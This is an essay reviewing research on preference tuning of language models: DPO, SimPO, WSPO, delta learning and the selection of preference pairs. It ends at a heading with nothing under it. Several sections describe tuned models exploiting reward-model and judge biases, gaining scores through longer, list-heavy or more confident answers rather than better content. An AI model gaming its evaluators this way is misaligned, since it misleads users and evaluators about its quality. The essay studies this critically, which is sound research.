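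In their appendix, Meng and colleagues compare three models' answers to a question about what language people speak in Argentina. All three correctly answer Spanish. A Llama 3 model that had only supervised fine-tuning before SimPO answers in one sentence. GPT-4 Turbo adds a paragraph on the Rioplatense dialect, and Llama-3-Instruct, also tuned with SimPO, covers the dialect in a numbered list of three features. Meng and colleagues prefer the list and call GPT-4 Turbo's paragraph hard to parse, but any of the three answers would do for someone who only wanted the name of the language.

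### How a small bias becomes a habit

The preference for style starts with the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. Annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer in the pair had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it.

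Suppose, to simplify, that these percentages reflect only a taste for lists or jargon. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Tuning then adds this gap, divided by β, to the log-odds that an answer has the feature. The table shows the effect on a feature that starts in 20% of answers.

| How often judges prefer the feature | Reward gap | Share after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
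|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 23% | 26% | 59% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 32% | 47% | 99% |
| 89.5% | 2.14 | 68% | 95% | nearly 100% |

With β = 0.1, a preference that annotators acted on in about two pairs out of three puts a list in almost every answer.

The last row is there because a reward model can exaggerate the bias in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while changing as little else as possible. When that feature was a list, preference models (reward models and LLM judges) chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the annotators' 65.5%, because the annotators judged ordinary pairs, where differences in content could also affect their choice.

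The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce models that behave differently.

The same arithmetic would also amplify a small preference for correct answers, but style is easier for the model to supply. The exact solution only reweights answers that the reference model might already give. A finished model can put almost any answer in a list, but it may have almost no chance of producing a fact it doesn't know. A formatting habit also carries over from one prompt to the next, whereas each new question needs different knowledge.

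Gains from formatting should run out, however. Once 99% of answers contain a list, lists add almost no reward variance, so further tuning can gain little from them. Answers can always get longer, so length is the stylistic feature most likely to keep growing over repeated rounds of tuning.

A bias in preference labels doesn't always change how the trained model writes. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tested whether answers containing "rather than" were more likely to be chosen in four preference datasets, adjusting for answer length. In two datasets with human labels, the odds were 37% and 24% higher for answers with the phrase. They were 9% higher in the GPT-4o-labelled data for the Tülu 3 models, and no higher in UltraFeedback. Yet Tülu 3 8B used the phrase no more often after preference tuning than after SFT. That comparison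 rests on few occurrences, and the bias in Tülu 3's data was small.

### Length and format bias since 2023

Length was the first of these biases that researchers studied closely. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues had shown by 2024 that raters prefer longer answers and that much of the measured gain from preference tuning came from length. Other groups then added length corrections to DPO's loss and to reward models, and AlpacaEval introduced a length-controlled win rate. Later work found that raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

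The corrections changed reward models, though not always for the better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a right one, with the right answer either at its normal length of about 170 words or padded to about 480. An unbiased model would do equally well either way. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did much better when the right answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when it was padded, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

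Other biases have lasted. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. Their scores also depended on whether the text resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. The same method didn't work well for the writing-style bias or for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

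LLM judges show a similar mixture. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) and one in plain prose. The formatting scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred plain prose. The length scores are calculated the same way, subtracting the share for the shorter answer from the share for the padded one.

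| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these judges favor markdown more than people do. The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

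Correcting for length alone would miss a preference for markdown. Arena-Hard v2.0 therefore adjusts its scores for both length and markdown, according to *JudgeArena* (2026). *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that its official judge is Gemini 2.5. Of the five models Soumik tested, the two Gemini 2.5 models had the strongest preference for markdown. Meng and colleagues used the original Arena-Hard, which adjusts for neither, and their AlpacaEval 2 scores correct only for length.

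### SOS-Bench

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of judged quality with checkable quality. The team combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which has 152,380 test items, each with a known correct answer. It scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately, as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

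Feuer and colleagues first compared how different tests ranked eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94), but Arena-Hard's correlations with them were only 0.51 and 0.40. The paper concludes that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of alignment. That claim is stronger than these figures support, because both correlations are positive and eight models are too few to estimate them well. The mismatch also isn't limited to LLM judges. Human votes on Chatbot Arena had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the same two collections.

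In another experiment, judges rated answers on five criteria as well as overall. The correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Each judge gave all its ratings together, so it may have given a high style rating to whichever answer it had already picked. A correlation of 0.999 makes that quite likely, so the result doesn't prove that style decides the overall score.

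In a better test, Feuer and colleagues changed a strong model's answers in one respect at a time and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96% and compression by 63%, while a factual error in every answer lowered it by only 13%. These changes weren't equally large, since the sarcastic version rewrote the whole answer in an obnoxious tone and the wrong version changed a single important fact. Still, if the judge scored mainly on accuracy, a major error in every answer should have lowered the score far more.

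In a comparison of training stages on SOS-Bench, starting from the Llama 3 8B base model, SFT mattered most. Larger SFT datasets with more varied prompts improved knowledge, instruction following and safety, and dataset size predicted the results better than how the data was selected. DPO on UltraFeedback, applied after SFT, had a quite different effect. Each table cell shows the score before and after DPO.

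| SFT data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

After DPO, the Arena-Hard scores of all three models rose, in one case by almost 23 points, while their knowledge scores fell by more than the half-point margin of error. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error. Only the Magpie model improved substantially on a checkable measure, gaining five points on safety. Even before DPO, that model had the best Arena-Hard score of the three and the worst scores for instruction following and safety.

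All three models had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so the table covers a first round of preference tuning. It shows that preference tuning can raise judges' ratings much more than it improves any checkable measure, but not that style accounts for a larger share of the gain in a model that has already been preference-tuned.

### Answers that grow with every round

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tracked answer length over three rounds of DPO. The starting model was OpenChat 3.5, a released chat model based on Mistral 7B. The first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In the next two, the latest model wrote pairs of answers and also served as the reference model, while a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in each pair.

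With ordinary DPO, answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew from about 1,400 characters to about 5,600 by the third round. They contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss from the second round onwards:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

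Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens, ρ_θ is the log-ratio from ordinary DPO, and α was 0.02. The extra term makes the pairs' starting weights unequal. A pair starts at 0.12 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and at 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
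|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length term | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The length term kept answers at about 2,000 characters and still gave the highest length-controlled win rate. The gain therefore did not require longer answers, although longer answers did inflate the raw win rate.

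The paper's text describes a much worse collapse, with the length-controlled win rate at 12% after three rounds without the term, but its results table gives 45.5%. The text most likely misreports a 12-point difference as a 12% win rate, because the raw rate of 57.6% is 12.1 points higher than 45.5%. If so, adjusting for the long answers lowered the model's win rate by 12 points, but the length-controlled rate still rose far above where it started.

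The extra rounds look worse on the other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, both three-round models scored lower than the one-round model, though the version with the length term was only 1.4 points behind. That version's GSM8K score fell from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. Much of the gain from the later rounds may have been specific to AlpacaEval.

Controlling length can also cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token and ran each penalty strength with four random seeds. The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer itself. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU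 stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

They interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, which the reward model also favours. Pressure to be brief may also have contributed more directly, because cutting expressions of doubt shortens an answer. Either way, shorter answers alone don't prove that tuning is improving substance again.

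### Knowledge and maths in the SimPO experiments

The appendix to *SimPO* allows a similar comparison on a finished model, because Meng and colleagues ran six academic tests on every model they trained. These are some of the results for Llama-3-Instruct. KTO learns from answers labelled good or bad individually rather than in pairs, and ORPO combines a preference loss with SFT.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
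|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 51.7 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 54.4 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 66.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 66.9 | 49.8 | 59.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 60.7 |

None of the nine methods changed either Instruct model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by more than 1.5 points. Maths scores fell, and the methods that raised Llama's chat score most generally lowered its maths score most, with a correlation of about −0.91 across the nine methods. This doesn't mean that one caused the other, because a method that changes the model more will tend to have larger effects of every kind, good and bad.

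Meng and colleagues suggest that the fall in maths scores could be due to the training data, the settings or a mismatch in how the test formats its prompts. A problem like likelihood displacement may also be involved, which is especially harmful in maths because one wrong token can spoil a solution. In a later set of runs with better labels, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised Llama's GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1, so improving chat scores doesn't necessarily lower maths scores.

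The TruthfulQA results are harder to explain by style. DPO raised Llama-3-Instruct's score by seven points and SimPO raised it by nine. Meng and colleagues used a version of the test that scores the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so longer or better-formatted text can't earn extra marks. They suspect that UltraFeedback contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. Mistral-Instruct's score hardly changed, but it had started 15 points higher.

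### Style that helps, and gains that aren't style

Good presentation can improve an answer. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer explanation may be what a beginner needs. In the controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models' choices about lists differed from the human majority's only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate for any feature tested. People apparently do like lists, so a model that uses more of them may be giving its users what they want. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, so the results don't support the same conclusion about vague answers.

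Human voters have also confirmed some of the gains measured with LLM judges. After SimPO, Gemma-2-9B-it moved from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. Presentation can sway voters too, so the higher ranking is stronger evidence that people preferred the new answers than that those answers were more accurate.

Length explains less of the gain in already-aligned models than one might expect. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO made the SFT-only Mistral's answers 62% longer and the SFT-only Llama's 46% longer. Mistral-Instruct's answers grew by 8%, and Llama-3-Instruct's shrank by 2% while its win rate rose by 14 points. In these experiments, the large increase in length came with the first round of preference tuning. If style accounts for Llama-3-Instruct's gain, the change must have been in formatting or tone, which neither AlpacaEval 2 nor the original Arena-Hard adjusts for.

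Judges still respond to content. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Some preference tuning also raises scores on tasks with checkable answers, as it did for maths in Olmo 3. In the SimPO experiments, KTO raised the SFT-only Mistral's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 38.5 and ORPO raised it to 42.2, although most other methods lowered it or raised it much less.

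The style explanation also doesn't easily explain why the finished Qwen2 7B gained almost nothing from DPO on any of the three chat benchmarks. If length and formatting were always an easy way to score higher with the judge, that model should have improved too. Alibaba's own tuning may have already given Qwen2 the style that GPT-4 scores highly, but that is the saturation explanation applied to style.

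## The case that the training data are the limit

DPO may have failed to improve Qwen2-7B-Instruct because of the training data, UltraFeedback. This dataset compares answers from 2023 models, and a later chat model may learn little from those comparisons. If that is the reason, preference tuning can still improve the model once developers find better answers, better labels or a better way to learn from the existing comparisons.

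### Two finished models that did improve

Zhu and colleagues raised the same Qwen2 model's Arena-Hard score from 39.7 to 49.6 without collecting any new preferences. Their method, weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), uses a small model as a go-between. They ran DPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with UltraFeedback and measured how much this changed the small model's probability for each answer. They then trained the 7B model to change its own probabilities in proportion:

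$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{small}}_{\mathrm{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{small}}_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here π_θ and π_ref refer to the 7B model, and the second logarithm is the small model's implicit reward divided by its β. The loss reaches zero when the 7B model's shift equals the small model's shift divided by γ. Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.1, so an answer that became 5% more probable under the small model should become about 63% more probable under the 7B model. The method needs only one answer per prompt rather than a pair of answers.

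DPO lowered the 7B model's score at all six values of β that Zhu and colleagues tried, between 0.05 and 3. It also failed to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose Arena-Hard score was 48.3 before DPO and 48.2 after. WSPO with a 1B model as the go-between raised that score to 57.2, even though the 1B model's own score had dropped from 12.6 to 11.2 after DPO.

The small models learned from UltraFeedback, so the dataset did contain something the larger models could use, but DPO failed to extract it. This rules out the simplest version of the data explanation, that the larger models had nothing left to learn from UltraFeedback. The limit could still be the training signal, which depends on both the preference pairs and how the method uses them.

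Some of WSPO's gain may come from amplifying the small model's signal, since γ = 0.1 multiplies that model's shift by ten. Zhu and colleagues checked this on the SFT-only 7B model, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. DPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 4.7 to 11.2. When they used the 7B model's own change under DPO as the signal and amplified it tenfold, the score reached 15.3. With the 1.5B model's signal, it reached 27.7. Amplification therefore accounts for about four of the 16 points that WSPO added beyond DPO, at least on this model. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why a small model's signal works so well.

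Gemma-2-9B-it made the other large gain, rising 21 points in length-controlled win rate to 72.4%. Meng and colleagues again trained the model on its own answers, this time with the SimPO loss and a stronger reward model than PairRM. The answers, labels and loss all differ from ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, so the result can't show which change mattered. Two experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that the labels mattered a good deal. DPO on the model's own answers added 14 points in *SimPO*, which used PairRM to rank them, and 25 in *InCo-DPO*, which used ArmoRM, although other settings may have differed too.

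### More from the same comparisons

Because preference labels rarely record how close a choice was, DPO can't tell a near-tie from a rout, or either from a mistake. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, recover some of the missing information without new data. They fit an ordinary reward model to the dataset, ask it how likely each chosen answer was to win, and use that probability, p̂, to soften the label. In place of DPO's weight for each pair, their method (DP3O) uses

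$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where α sets how far to trust the original label. Setting α to 1 gives DPO, in which every pair starts at 0.5. With α = 0.5, a pair that the reward model considers a clear win (p̂ = 0.9) starts at 0.45, and one that looks mislabelled (p̂ = 0.1) starts at 0.05, so the model nearly ignores it.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a "golden" reward model to define the true preferences and trained Pythia 2.8B on them. The win rates below are averages over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers.

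| Method | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| Three rounds of DPO on new answers | 72.7 | 54.4 |

Better labels helped most when the original labels were bad. The paper describes DP3O as comparable to repeated DPO, but with clean labels it recovered only about half of the difference. DP3O also helped less on real data. For SFT-only Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B tuned on UltraFeedback, it beat DPO by 2.5 and 1.1 points of length-controlled win rate and tied with it on MT-Bench. If poor labels were the main reason models gain so little from UltraFeedback, one would expect larger improvements over DPO.

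### Learning from two weak answers

SFT trains a model to imitate, so a dataset stops being useful for SFT once the model writes better answers than the dataset contains. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning doesn't have this limit. Two weak answers can improve a stronger model if one is clearly better than the other, because the difference between them (the delta) gives a direction in which to improve.

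Their simplest experiment uses the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

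SFT pulled the model down towards three headings. DPO trained it to use more headings, and because nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop, it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The experiment confirms that a model can go far beyond the chosen answers, but the result gives little reason to want this.

General quality changed much less. Geng and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 50,000 prompts with answers from a 3B model in the same family. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could easily be noise, but the 1.1-point difference between the two preference-tuned versions fits the hypothesis.

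The larger result comes from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an SFT-only model from the Allen Institute. Geng and colleagues took the chosen answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the rejected ones from the 1.5B model in the same family, without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The institute's own preference data raised it to 63.0, though its answers came from models as large as 72B and its GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. The average gain is still over four points without AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat using a judge model.

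The 3B Qwen model was "weak" only in the sense that it was no better than the Tülu model overall. It scored 63 on MATH against Tülu's 31, so Tülu could have learned maths simply from seeing better answers. A clearer case is the run in which Llama 3.2 3B supplied the preferred answers and Llama 3.2 1B the rejected ones. The 3B model scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below Tülu's 76.0, and DPO still raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

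### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes by drawing a flat boundary. Let α₀ be the cosine of the angle between the student's parameters and the correct ones, so that 1 means perfect. Let α_c and α_r be the same measure for two teachers, the first stronger than the second. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels moves it in the right direction if

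$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0 N \;>\; 0$$

N measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's own errors. In a model with many parameters, that difference and those errors are usually almost unrelated, so N is small. Any gap between the teachers is then enough to improve the student, even if neither teacher is better than the student.

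The factor 1 − α₀² matters for finished models because it shrinks as the student improves, from 0.75 at α₀ = 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. The same two teachers can therefore improve a better student less, and a smaller unlucky overlap in errors is enough to cancel the improvement. In this toy setting, at least, the data explanation implies a form of saturation.

### How large the difference must be

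Geng and colleagues tested how much contrast a preference dataset needs by building one from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and always labelling the larger model's answer as preferred. GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. After DPO, the Tülu model's benchmark average rose with the gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The institute's own preference data fell on the same curve.

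The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers did not always predict how much DPO helped. DPO made the Tülu model worse when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Both chosen and rejected answers became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is far weaker than Tülu, helped less than the gap predicted.

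The Allen Institute ran into the problem of too little contrast while building Olmo 3. It replaced the judge for its earlier preference data with a better one, GPT-4.1, and used newer models to write the answers. The new dataset was no better than the old one, and some versions were worse. The institute concluded that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed because nearly all the models were now good. It fixed this by including answers from weak models in every set and always rejecting the worst answer.

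### Preference tuning in Olmo 3

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 is a harder test of delta learning, because most of its benchmarks have checkable answers. As with Olmo 3 Instruct, the institute paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. It then trained a 7B development checkpoint in two ways.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
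| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (explicit constraints) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The model got worse when trained on the chosen answers as examples, but improved when the same answers were paired with worse ones. Style can't easily explain a seven-point gain on competition maths. The chosen answers weren't weak in the usual sense, since they came from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on these benchmarks. The institute suspects they were worse than the examples the checkpoint had already been trained on. This is plausible, because the institute had tested many of the earlier coding and instruction-following answers for correctness, but not the new ones.

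DPO also gave the model a better starting point for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The average score was 70.1 after SFT. Adding reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These are single runs, so differences of a point may not mean much. Reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points against 1.8), but the final model was better. On AIME, the DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve a problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that DPO helped the model find new solutions, rather than only making it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

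### The dispute over the chosen answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They hold that the quality of the chosen answer largely determines how well DPO works and that the rejected answer matters much less. Their theory starts from the distribution that minimises DPO's loss. If π_w and π_l are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected answers come, and the two draws are independent, then

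$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula for the tuned model reduces to π_w, the distribution of the chosen answers. The tuned model's answers are then exactly as good as the chosen ones, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve.

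However, the formula doesn't impose that limit in general. Suppose a model gives a good answer 90% of the time, while the chosen answers in its training data are good only 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. SFT on the chosen answers would pull the model down towards 60%. Under the formula with β = 1, the odds of a good answer rise from 9 to about 20, which is a probability of 95%, and a smaller β raises them further. The formula therefore predicts delta learning rather than counting against it.

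The experiments are a more serious challenge. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. They then built datasets that varied either the quality of the chosen answers or the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, while keeping the other about the same. They too started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The table shows the resulting changes in score.

| Change to the data | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
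|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | +8.7 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Better chosen answers, small gap | +7.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Much of this is compatible with delta learning. Geng and colleagues also found that widening an already clear gap adds little, and the gaps here were clear. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, even a gap of 1.3 means the higher-scoring answer is preferred 79% of the time. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has almost nothing to learn from when the two distributions nearly coincide.

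Another of their results seems to contradict Olmo 3, but it covers a different case. They prove that if the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps supplying the rejected ones, DPO with a small β is approximately SFT on the chosen answers. In practice the two scored similarly, at 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback's prompts. Olmo 3's rejected answers instead came from a far weaker model, which gives DPO a contrast that SFT on the chosen answers lacks.

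The findings conflict when the chosen answers are already as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that improving them further, from the level of a 3B Qwen model to that of a 72B one, made no significant difference to the best result they could get. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers helped throughout. The conflict is partly due to the benchmarks, since the effect in Pan's experiments is largest on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng's average is mostly of tests with checkable answers. The starting quality of the chosen answers may explain more. Many of UltraFeedback's answers come from models weaker than Tülu, and Geng and colleagues also found that the chosen answer's quality matters when it is worse than the model's own. Scoring the Tülu model's own answers with Pan's reward model would show whether the chosen answers in Pan's experiments were already as good.

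### Choosing which pairs to label

If a model learns little from most pairs, a developer should be able to get the same gain from fewer of them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each of UltraFeedback's prompts. A reward model predicted the quality of every answer and the uncertainty of each prediction, and a selection rule picked two answers for an LLM judge to compare. The reward model then learned from the LLM's judgments before the next batch.

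Two of the rules select pairs with a large gap in scores. DRTS randomly draws two sets of plausible scores from the reward model's predictions, then pairs the best answer in one set with the worst in the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose scores could differ most, given the uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues compared both rules with older methods by running DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The middle column below shows the average gain across GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

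| How the pairs were chosen | Gain on three checkable tests | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Two answers at random | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 8.3 | 25.9 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 6.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 7.7 | 31.6 |

With the same prompts, pairs with a large gap doubled the gain on checkable tests and multiplied the judged gain by eight or more. Between 5,000 and 10,000 of these pairs improved models more than 60,000 random pairs did. This is the most direct evidence that UltraFeedback's pairs, and not its prompts, limit improvement. Using fewer pairs reduces only the labeling, because the pipeline still has to generate answers from 30 models.

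DTS is a useful test of the claim that the chosen answer is what matters. It finds strong answers but pairs them with other strong answers, and the resulting dataset was worse than a random one, so a good chosen answer evidently needs to be paired with a worse one.

The Qwen pairs needed no labels and performed about as well as DRTS, but they were less dependable. They produced a much worse reward model than random pairs, and their advantage largely disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO or IPO, another preference-tuning method. Every Qwen pair contrasts the same two models, so a model trained on them may learn those models' peculiarities along with what makes a response better.

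### The gap in the evidence

The main weakness of the data explanation is that most of its best evidence comes from models that had not yet been preference-tuned. Geng, Pan and Melikidze all got their main results from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the Olmo 3 experiments also began after SFT. These results show that better pairs help a model in its first round of preference tuning, when gains are usually large anyway.

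Geng and colleagues tried weak pairs on a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then ran DPO on the rest. The model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.5, about a tenth of the gain that the Qwen pairs gave the Tülu model. The comparison is suggestive because both models descend from the same base model, but it is not clean because the datasets and the set of benchmarks differ.

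| Model | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| The same after DPO on Qwen pairs | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no extra tuning | 43.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 24.9 |

On the three checkable tests, delta learning raised the Tülu model's scores to almost exactly those of Meta's finished model. Only its judged chat score ended well above that of Meta's model. This pattern fits the saturation explanation very well.

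Most of the large gains on finished models are also gains in LLM judges' ratings. WSPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate by 16 points but left its GSM8K score at 77.9 and lowered its MMLU score by half a point. TruthfulQA was the exception among the benchmarks, with a gain of six points. The model's raw win rate rose by 20 points, which suggests that its answers also got longer. Gemma's 21-point gain also comes from an LLM judge's ratings, so in both cases the model may mainly have learned a style that the judge scores highly.

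Olmo 3 is one clear case of a finished model gaining checkable skill, though not from preference pairs. Olmo 3 Think 32B had already been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning when the Allen Institute released it. The institute then continued the reinforcement learning on the same prompts, from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, but fell by five points on AlpacaEval 2. The model was still improving when the institute ran out of computing time and stopped.

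## Where the explanations disagree and how to test them

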